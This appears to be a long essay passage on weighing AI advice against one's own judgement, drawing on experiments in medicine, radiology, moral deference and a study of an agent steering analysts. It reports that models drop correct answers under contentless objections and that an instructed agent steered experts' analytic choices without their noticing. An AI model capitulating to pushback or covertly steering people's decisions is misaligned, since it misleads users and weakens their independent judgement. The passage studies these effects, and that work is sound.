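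Asking the same model again is usually a much weaker check, because a model with a fixed misconception can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered hard science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the cases, at least 80% of its answers to a question were the same, but 48% of those majority answers were wrong.

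Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that an AI had produced. Two reviews by the model that had apparently produced the work, each in a new conversation, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different leading model raised the figure to 56.7%. But this combination didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by the second model, so the improvement may have come from the second model's ability rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model.

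If the man asks a second AI about the medicines, he should give it the same facts in a new conversation and leave out the first AI's answer. Song describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers that could see previous conclusions merely endorsed them. A second AI that sees the first answer may do the same, and he would then learn very little from its agreement.

### Giving the AI what it lacked

Soon after a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was announced, a blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had previously believed the conjecture. According to the post, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and asked for a source. Claude's general reliability in mathematics didn't help, because it didn't know about the counterexample. A second AI that also lacked the news would probably have made the same mistake.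 The user could do better by pasting in the counterexample's three formulas and three points, which the AI could then check.

The man can likewise tell the AI about his mother's rash if he forgot to mention it, and the AI can then make the adjustment that Elga's guru rule requires. If the answer changes, he learns that the rash matters, and if not, he learns that missing this fact probably didn't make the AI wrong.

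Telling the AI that he disagrees is quite different. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged answers from 14 models with scripted objections such as "That's completely false". The objections didn't depend on whether an answer was right, so they carried no information about its correctness. In 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%.

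About 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were right. If the models dropped answers to these questions as often as they dropped answers overall, at least 11 of every 15 dropped answers were right. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a small older model, did so in 40%. Larger and newer models weren't consistently less likely to drop their claims.

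Suppose a model reverses its answer after 40% of objections, whether the answer was right or wrong. The man tells it that he thinks the medicines are safe, and it switches to his view. The reversal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so his credence in the first answer should stay where it was before he objected. If the model reversed its answer twice as often when it was wrong, the reversal would be some evidence against the first answer, but it would lower his credence only from 0.95 to about 0.90.

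He also shouldn't judge by the model's tone, because a model may apologise and then repeat its original claim. A third of the replies in the experiment contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68% of the replies without one.

To learn whether a fact matters, he should therefore add the fact without saying what he concludes from it. If he has already told the AI his opinion, he can start two new conversations with the same facts, hinting in one that he thinks the medicines are safe and in the other that he thinks they aren't. If the AI agrees with the hint both times, he should ignore both answers.

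### What a check is worth

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 1% of them wrong. A user has a check that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct answers. The check will flag eight of the ten wrong answers and about 20 of the 990 correct ones. That makes about 28 flagged answers, of which about 29% are wrong.

An error is therefore about 29 times as likely in a flagged answer as it was before the check, but the AI's answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. If the user reversed every flagged answer, they would correct eight mistakes and introduce about 20, reducing the number of right answers from 990 to about 978. They would do better to investigate the flagged answers further. The unflagged answers also become more trustworthy, since only about one in 500 is wrong.

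Whether the check is worth making depends on what it costs and on how bad the errors are. Let e be the AI's error rate, s the share of errors that the check catches, and f the share of all answers that it flags. Let c be the cost of the check, k the cost of looking into a flag, and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer. If looking into a flag always settles the question, the check repays its cost when:

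e × s × L > c + f × k

Suppose the check takes one minute and a call to a pharmacist settles each flagged question in ten. Over 1,000 answers, the user spends 1,000 minutes on checks and about 278 on calls to catch eight errors, or about 160 minutes per error. The check is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer would waste more than 160 minutes of the user's time or do equivalent harm. It is clearly worthwhile for a question about combining medicines, where a wrong answer could be dangerous, but not for a film time.

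The same check becomes less useful as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Answers flagged in 1,000 | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Minutes spent per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 68% | 40 |
| 1% | 28 | 29% | 160 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 4% | 1,510 |

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the user could improve accuracy by reversing flagged answers, though ringing the pharmacist would be even better. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, 24 out of 25 flags are false alarms. The user may then start ignoring the flags, in which case the check isn't worth the effort.

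When an error could be fatal, the user may decide to skip the one-minute check and ring about every answer. That would take 10,000 minutes and catch all ten errors. They would spend about 8,700 more minutes than if they used the check first, and would catch two more errors. That is about 73 hours for each extra error caught, which is worth spending to save a mother's life.

These calculations depend on the 80% figure being accurate. One way to measure it is to plant errors, as Song did, but planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones an AI really makes. If the check is another AI, it may miss the errors that both systems make. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find which mistakes the judges share. Even this gives only a rough estimate when errors are rare. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time will make about five mistakes on 100 trusted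 examples. If the second AI shares three of them, the true rate of sharing could plausibly be from about 15% to 95%.

### When no step can be verified

Suppose the man asks whether his mother would live longer without either medicine. He can't look up the answer or work it out, and he can't check any prediction soon enough to help. Other AI systems have probably learned from the same studies. He can still test the AI on drug trials that finished after its training, but he doesn't know how well its record on those trials predicts its accuracy on a question about one woman.

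He should allow for this in his credence. If he thinks there is an even chance that the 95% record carries over, and that otherwise the AI is no better than a coin toss, his credence in its answer should be 0.725. His own opinion might then matter more than it did before. If he were right 70% of the time on such questions, with errors independent of the AI's, his disagreement would lower his credence to about 0.53. But he can't check his own record on these questions any better than he can check the AI's, and he may also be no better than a coin toss, in which case his opinion should leave his credence at 0.725.

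He can also look for a choice that will do little harm if the AI is wrong. His mother's doctor may be able to reduce one medicine gradually, watch for problems and restart it if they appear. This won't show whether she would live longer without both medicines, but it lets them act on a credence of 0.725 without committing to stopping both.

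## Comparing these rules with how people use better advice

If the man in the running example weighed the two answers correctly, he would score 950, as the AI does. Real people may side with themselves too often, and they would then do worse than the AI, as Raz's track record argument implies. Someone who knew he did this would have a practical reason to stop weighing, even if weighing is rational in principle.

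### What an experiment has to measure

An experiment on this question needs three scores: people alone, the AI alone, and people who have seen the AI's answer. Many trials don't measure the AI alone. Gommers and colleagues published a Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. That is the right comparison for a health service choosing between the two arrangements, but it doesn't show what the radiologists added, because the trial didn't test the AI alone.

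In the running example, a user who sides with himself in a tenth of disagreements gets 925 questions right. A trial that compared this only with his unaided score of 700 would show a large improvement, although he would have got 25 more right by always following the AI.

To see where people gain or lose, we also need to know which answers they reject. In the terms used in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a corrective override rejects a wrong answer and a detrimental override rejects a right one. Suppose an AI is right on a share p of yes-or-no questions, and people reject a share c of its wrong answers and a share d of its right ones. Then:

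people's accuracy with the AI − the AI's accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × d

People beat the AI only if c/d exceeds the odds that the AI is right, which is the same condition as the override rule. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be above 19. Someone who rejects 60% of its wrong answers must therefore reject less than about 3% of its right ones to beat it.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

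In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly on AI that didn't generate text or images. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. People using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

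*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) repeats one of their examples, in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. If these were yes-or-no questions, the AI's 18-point lead came entirely from disagreements. People who kept their own answers in a random 22% of disagreements would lose about four of those points, as in the example. The 2024 analysis suggested that people who were worse than the AI at the task were also bad at deciding when to trust it.

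When people were better than the AI, using it tended to improve their performance. The losses came when the AI was better, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), and neither the AI's explanations nor its stated confidence accounted for the differences between studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. So newer AI systems might have solved the problem.

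Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse, by 0.35, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

That second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It also includes cases where people were better than the AI, so it isn't a direct estimate of what happens when someone consults a better judge. Taking whichever solo score was higher in each experiment slightly favours the solo performer, since a lucky score is more likely to be the higher one. AI agents found and read the papers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, a similar loss in two sets of studies that barely overlap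 is decent evidence that people often fail to get the full benefit of good advice.

The results also varied widely. People and AI did relatively well when they handled different parts of a task. This differs somewhat from weighing two opinions on the same question, and it leaves fewer chances to overrule a better judge.

Clinical studies show much the same pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 of them in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that combining the two rarely gives the full benefit of both.

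### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that can show what people did wrong, which an average can't. They asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes without. They also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never received. The radiologists gave a probability for each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

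The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Most of the radiologists would therefore have done better by adopting the AI's figure. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

Yet the radiologists' judgements contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Agarwal and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher probability of having it than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, while a formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgements scored 0.88. Weighing the two could therefore have improved on the AI alone, but the radiologists didn't achieve that improvement.

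Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

Someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so seeing the AI's prediction can only improve their decisions. Suppose the man in the running example gives the AI's evidence half the weight it deserves by taking the square root of its 19 to 1 odds. When they disagree, his credence in the AI's answer will be about 0.65 instead of 0.89, but he will still give that answer. He would override the AI only if he gave its evidence less than about 29% of its proper weight. Radiologists are surer of some cases than others, though, so the same mistake can change their decision when they feel sure.

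Treating the two judgements as independent can do real harm because it counts shared evidence twice. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray makes a condition three times as likely as not, and both the radiologist and the AI rely on that shadow alone. The right credence is 0.75. If she treats the AI's opinion as new evidence, the odds become 9 to 1 and her credence rises to 0.9. Even if she gives the AI's opinion only half its weight, her credence is 0.84. She can therefore trust the AI too little and still become too confident because it agrees with her.

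The predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and harmed them when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain but harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. This gives some support to Lackey's suggestion that a person's certainty can be a useful sign, at least when the person is a trained radiologist. But it shows only that confident radiologists did better without the AI's predictions than with them, not that they did better than the AI.

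Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its predictions. In practice this is close to preemption, since somebody decides who the better judge is and then doesn't mix the two judgements. But their reason is different from Grundmann's, because they think mixing would be worth doing if radiologists did it correctly.

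The experiment measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists who had seen the clinical history, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. This may favour the radiologists, who could share the specialists' habits. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and a newer system that could also read the clinical history might leave radiologists with less to add.

### When people match or beat the AI

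In a trial published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The physicians gained almost nothing from using the model, although it was much better at the cases than they were. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

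In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve on that result using the same cases and scoring. They instructed GPT-4 to list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and to criticise both. The 70 physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% if they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

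The difference between the AI and the physicians using it could have been due to chance, but the trial wasn't large enough to detect small differences reliably, so it doesn't show that the physicians matched the AI. Where the physicians had answered first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

In the quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people with two AI advisers did better than either adviser. Alone, people got slightly more than a third of the questions right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. People with both advisers got 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to pick would have got about three quarters.

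The table gives the scores from the experiments that measured all three.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example from the 2024 meta-analysis | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Trial with 50 physicians (2024) | 74% | about 90% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85% |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | just over a third | just over half | 81.7% |

Quiz questions may suit people unusually well. Someone who can't remember the name of a river may recognise it when an AI suggests it, so checking the answer is easier than finding it. A clue in one AI's wrong answer can also remind them of the right one. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AIs' answers, but those must often have been right for the team to beat a perfect choice between the two. By contrast, hearing "unsafe" doesn't help the man with the leaflets see whether it is true.

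In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), some workers were also more accurate than the AI when they had its help, although none exceeded its 85% accuracy alone. About a quarter fewer workers did so when other people could see how much they relied on the AI. So people may underweight good advice partly because they don't want to look dependent on it.

People's answers can also add information when people don't weigh them against the AI's themselves. A study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, described in analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, found that combining human and AI diagnoses gave the most accurate results because people and AI make different mistakes. This fits the radiologists' case, where a formula could use the radiologists' opinions better than they could.

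In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw the AI's answer first. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes another experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first didn't improve their overall accuracy either. Writing down your opinion first keeps it independent of the AI's, but you still have to give it the right weight afterwards.

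It is also safer not to show the AI that opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first.

### Following advice that is wrong

Other experiments seem to show the opposite fault. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so that following it would not be a sensible way to get the right answer.

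In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared unrequested. Across the conditions with no money at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated their confidence in their answers at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it.

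People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could avoid any loss by declining every question. Those without AI answered 33% of questions correctly and declined 21%, losing about 8 cents on average over six questions. Those with AI answered 17% correctly and declined 2%, losing about 38 cents.

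This is a problem for Keren's proposal that people should suspend judgement when they disagree with an authority, because an AI's answer seems to make them less willing to do so. It is weaker evidence about preemption, because neither Grundmann nor Lange would tell people to defer to an AI that they have no good reason to think reliable on such questions. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same extent. Several leading models also got most of the film questions right, so the experiment doesn't measure how reliable AI systems are.

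Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning questions with an optional AI and secretly varied whether its answers were right. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that participants consulted the AI more than half the time and, when they did, adopted its wrong answers more than 80% of the time. If an AI is right 95% of the time, people who reject fewer than 20% of its wrong answers can be more accurate than it only if they reject no more than about 1% of its right ones.

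Trained clinicians also follow bad advice. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians judged why patients had severe breathing problems. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI help. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over.

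Some of the clinicians could have noticed the bias from images highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, which could be bones that indicate age rather than anything in the lungs. But the images recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. The experiment also measured the same clinicians without AI, so it shows that the biased advice made them perform worse than they would have alone.

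### What planted errors can and can't show

Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half got error-free advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. In one case with an error, Bihorac reports, the patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with one muscle disease, but the AI suggested a different muscle disease and cited a test that wasn't in the case the physicians were given.

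Physicians with error-free AI advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. This is clear evidence that the errors worsened the physicians' performance. But every physician could consult the AI, so the trial doesn't show whether those with flawed advice would have done better without any.

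They may even have done better than their adviser. If each planted error made the AI's diagnosis wrong, following it throughout would have scored at most 50%, well below 76.1%. Suppose that the flawed advice made no difference in the three cases without errors, so that the physicians were right in 90.5% of those. They must then have been right in about 62% of the cases with errors. They avoided the AI's mistake about 62% of the time and missed the right diagnosis about 10% of the time when the AI had it, a ratio of about 6.5. That is ample for an adviser that is wrong half the time and far too low for one that is right 95% of the time. (The ratio also counts physicians who didn't consult the AI. NEJM Clinician puts the share who did at about 70%.)

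A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues allows a fuller calculation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. With each mammogram, they saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

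Since the scale has several categories, a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The ratio in the table counts a suggestion as corrected only if the radiologist chose the right category. It divides the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected by the share of right suggestions that they changed to wrong ones.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Ratio | Overall accuracy if 30% of suggestions are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
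|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 | 62% | 77% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 64% | 78% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.6 | 71% | 80% |
| Following every suggestion | 100% | 0% | – | 70% | 95% |

Because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, radiologists did better than the suggestions only if their ratio was above 2.3. Only the most experienced radiologists achieved this, and they gained about half a correct reading per 40 mammograms. The others would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

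Whether radiologists lose more by trusting AI too much or too little depends on how often it is wrong, and the researchers chose that rate in this experiment. The usual lesson drawn from it is that radiologists trust AI too much, since their accuracy fell so sharply when the AI was wrong. The last column shows what would happen if they behaved the same way but the AI were right 95% of the time. In 1,000 mammograms, the most experienced radiologists would fail to correct about 27 of the AI's 50 mistakes and give wrong answers in about 168 of the 950 cases it got right, so most of their errors would come from trusting it too little.

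They probably wouldn't behave exactly the same way. After a long run of good suggestions, they might reject fewer right ones but also stop looking for mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. So the last column shows why the error rate matters, but it isn't a forecast of what would happen in a clinic.

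The ten good suggestions at the start also complicate the result. If the radiologists could tell that all ten were right and knew nothing else about the system, a credence of about 0.92 in the next suggestion would have been reasonable, but the later suggestions were right only 70% of the time. A radiologist who relied on them too much may have been responding sensibly to a misleading record. She could have noticed that accuracy had dropped only from the first few surprising suggestions.

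## Deciding when accuracy is not the only aim

So far, the man has wanted only true beliefs and the right degree of confidence in them. But people also think for other reasons. He may want to know why two medicines clash, so that he can cope when his mother's prescription changes. If his question is moral, he may feel that he ought to make up his own mind. A doctor who follows an AI every day for ten years may find that she can no longer manage without it. So someone might have good reason to keep thinking for themselves even when following the AI would give the most accurate answer.

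### Understanding the answer

When the philosopher Józef Maria Bocheński was learning to fly, his instructor asked him to plan a long flight. He planned to pass one point at 9,500 feet and continue to a second. The instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor set off in his plane without answering, and Bocheński eventually followed. Jäger retells the story to suggest that an authority may not have considered a layperson's reasons. Even if the instructor had considered them all, giving Bocheński a good route for that day hardly helped him learn to plan the next one.

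In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian" approach to authority and proposes a "Socratic" one. A Socratic authority helps you see how much each of your own reasons is worth and how it fits with the others. Jäger thinks seeing this is a large part of understanding a subject. Good teachers routinely help pupils see where they were right and where they went wrong, rather than wanting them to throw out their reasons and copy down the answer.

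Suppose the man tells the AI that he found no warning in the leaflets. The AI could repeat that the medicines are unsafe together, or it could ask him how many people had taken both when the manufacturer wrote the leaflet. He might then realise that a missing warning is good evidence of safety only if many people have taken both medicines, which will help him judge the next pair too. Jäger points out that Plato's Socrates could help people in this way without knowing the answer himself. So an AI that was no better than the man at judging medicines might still improve his understanding.

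Jäger thinks preemption is badly suited to explaining this kind of help, but a person can believe something on authority and still work through the reasons for it. A student who reads in a textbook that a theorem is true has excellent grounds for believing it. She can still study the proof, and if she seems to find a gap, she will sensibly suspect that the mistake is hers before she suspects the textbook. Studying the proof gives her understanding, even though her belief still rests on the textbook. Zagzebski can accept this, since for her replacing your reasons doesn't mean ignoring them.

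The preemptionist and the defender of total evidence will give different advice only if the work turns up a problem. Suppose the man finds an argument that the medicines are safe, which the AI's explanation doesn't address. If the AI has probably considered that kind of argument, a preemptionist will tell him to ask the AI about it and keep his credence at 0.95 in the meantime. A defender of total evidence will let him become a little less sure straight away. Both can tell him to ask, so wanting to understand gives him no reason to prefer either view.

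It does give him a reason to choose his adviser differently. Jäger notes that one person can be ahead of you in knowledge and another in understanding. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, but gives a correct explanation for only 80% of its right answers and none of its wrong ones. The man should then be 95% sure of an answer but only 76% sure of the explanation.

### Deferring on moral questions

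Suppose the man's mother has stopped taking one of her medicines and asks him not to tell his sister, who also looks after her. He asks an AI whether to keep the secret. The AI has the same facts he does, and it answers that he should tell his sister.

In 2009 the philosopher Sarah McGrath called this kind of reliance pure moral deference. It is pure because the adviser supplies only the moral verdict, not other information such as how dangerous it is to stop the medicine. Few people would object if the man relied on a doctor for that information and then drew his own moral conclusion. But many find it odd to believe an action is wrong just because somebody told you it is. McGrath finds this puzzling because, if there are moral facts, it isn't clear why we shouldn't rely on experts about them as we do in medicine.

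Alison Hills argued in the same year that we have strong reasons not to defer on moral questions even when deferring would give us moral knowledge. We would still lack moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities that includes explaining in your own words why an action is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. With only the AI's answer, the man can't tell whether he should still break his promise if his sister lived abroad. Hills also thinks that a morally worthy action is one that a person does for the reasons that make it right. If he tells his sister because of the AI's answer, and not because she might otherwise give their mother the wrong dose, he does the right thing but deserves less credit.

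David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014 by appealing to the interests of the people a mistake would harm. If someone is right about 70% of moral questions and their adviser about 95%, they will act wrongly six times as often if they rely on their own judgment. Enoch argues that we shouldn't expose other people to this extra risk for the sake of our own moral achievement. He accepts that someone who defers is missing something valuable, but doesn't think it justifies the risk to others.

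Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that there is nothing wrong with relying on moral advice as such. People often ask friends what they ought to do, especially when they suspect that their own interests are affecting their judgement. For instance, a friend may judge better than someone who is dreading an argument with his sister. On Sliwa's account, the examples that make moral deference look bad are odd because we worry about what else is the matter with somebody who has to ask whether cruelty is wrong.

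Enoch seems right about cases like this one, where the man's mistake would hurt someone else. The man can follow the advice now and think about the reasons later, so he loses some credit for this action but can still come to understand it. Hills's argument is stronger when a mistake would do little harm, because the man can then judge for himself and learn from doing so.

But all this assumes that he has found a better moral judge, and McGrath pointed out in 2011 how hard that is to check. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we can mark moral answers only by using moral judgement, our own or other people's. An AI that scores 95% on a set of moral questions has agreed with whoever marked them 95% of the time. If the man notices that whenever he has changed his mind over the years, he has moved to the AI's view, that is some evidence that the AI is the better judge,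 unless he moved because it kept persuading him.

 

We rarely have the evidence we would need to treat an AI as an authority on moral questions, even if it is one. Bostrom may be right that a superintelligence would judge them better than we do, but we would struggle to confirm it.

Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us (guest post)*, describes Pensatura, a prototype AI system that he and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to supply "philosophy on demand" for decisions that depend partly on ethics. It records each argument's premises and how they are supposed to support the conclusion. Users can follow this record, which partly answers Hills's objection. It doesn't answer McGrath's, because somebody still has to judge whether the moral premises are true. Clay asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success. Justin Weinberg, who edits the site that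 published the post, doubts that philosophy is mainly about getting answers.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Grundmann's argument for preemption no longer holds when the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Experts constantly face such questions because they have to choose what to measure, and how, before they can calculate anything.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far an AI agent affects those choices. They asked 50 people who work in causal inference (using data to find out what causes what) to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and then recommended whether to extend or end the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices the analysts faced.

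| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare how much they changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All the cooperative's members | Only farms in the programme |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Extend it |

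Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) ("Experts follow the agent without noticing"), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have matched it half the time by chance, so 86% is the rate we would expect if the agent had determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts had chosen independently in the rest. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

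The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So even if the analysts had resisted the agent's advice about what to recommend, the coin flips could still have largely determined their conclusion.

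When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. People also fail to acknowledge influences other than AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly didn't.

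The analysts may have been rational, because they had some reason to trust the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) ("AI quietly leads experts astray") reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses that people did without it and only 6% of those they did with it. And if both options are defensible, letting the agent choose between them doesn't make the analysis worse.

The cooperative could still complain, because whether to prioritise yield per hectare or yield for the money depends on what its members want, and the agent had no special knowledge of that. If one measure favours extending the programme and the other favours ending it, the members need to know that the recommendation depends on which measure is used. An analyst who reports only one result will make the recommendation look firmer than it is. KIberblick reports that the analysts who always took the agent's side were as confident in their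 recommendations as the others.

This agent had instructions to argue for one side, so the 86% doesn't measure how often people follow an ordinary agent. The study also used only one task, with invented data, and its analysts knew the methods but not the subject. But an agent without instructions isn't neutral either. In a separate test, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If fifty cooperatives used it, their reports might agree mostly because they shared an adviser, in which case they wouldn't be fifty independent opinions.

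KIberblick suggests noting your own preference before you ask the AI. That at least makes you notice that there is a choice, but it may not protect the preference for long, since most analysts who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. Asking for the best case for both options seems more useful, as does Turner's rule that before signing an analysis he should be able to explain his choices and how the alternatives would change the conclusion.

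### What repeated deference does to judgement

Following a machine's advice is often rational when it is reliably better than one's own judgment, but doing so over a career may erode the abilities people need to keep control of the machine. The law professor Thomas A. Smith argues this in an essay, *The Death of Judgment?*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). Institutions can speed up this erosion by requiring reasons only from staff who depart from a recommendation. Lange also worries that people's skills will atrophy.

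Kant blamed intellectual dependence on a lack of courage. Smith thinks this diagnosis doesn't fit, because each decision to defer was sound, so telling people to be braver won't help.

In the earlier example, 100 people who were each right 70% of the time could tell that an AI was wrong by counting how many of them disagreed with it. About 30 would disagree if it was right, and about 70 if it was wrong. Suppose that after years of deferring to the AI, each person's own judgment is right only 55% of the time. Their decisions are no worse, because they were all going to follow the AI anyway. But now about 45 will disagree if the AI is right and 55 if it is wrong. Chance alone could easily move either number by five or more, so they can no longer learn much about whether the AI is wrong by counting disagreements.

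Smith separates decisions about your own life from decisions that officials make for others. The man deciding about his own medicines can weigh for himself how much he values taking part. A judge can't base her participation on how much she personally values it, because the people in her court have a claim to a decision from someone who can answer for it. This complicates Enoch's argument that concern for others favours whoever is more accurate. Smith would let the judge use the machine's analysis if she adopts it as her own and doesn't merely sign it. She would presumably need to understand it well enough to defend it, which is the kind of understanding Jäger wants authorities to provide.

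He also warns that a system that prepares the case file can determine which questions reach the judge. The analysts were in much the same position when they made their recommendations, since the agent had already influenced the four earlier choices.

### The colonoscopy study

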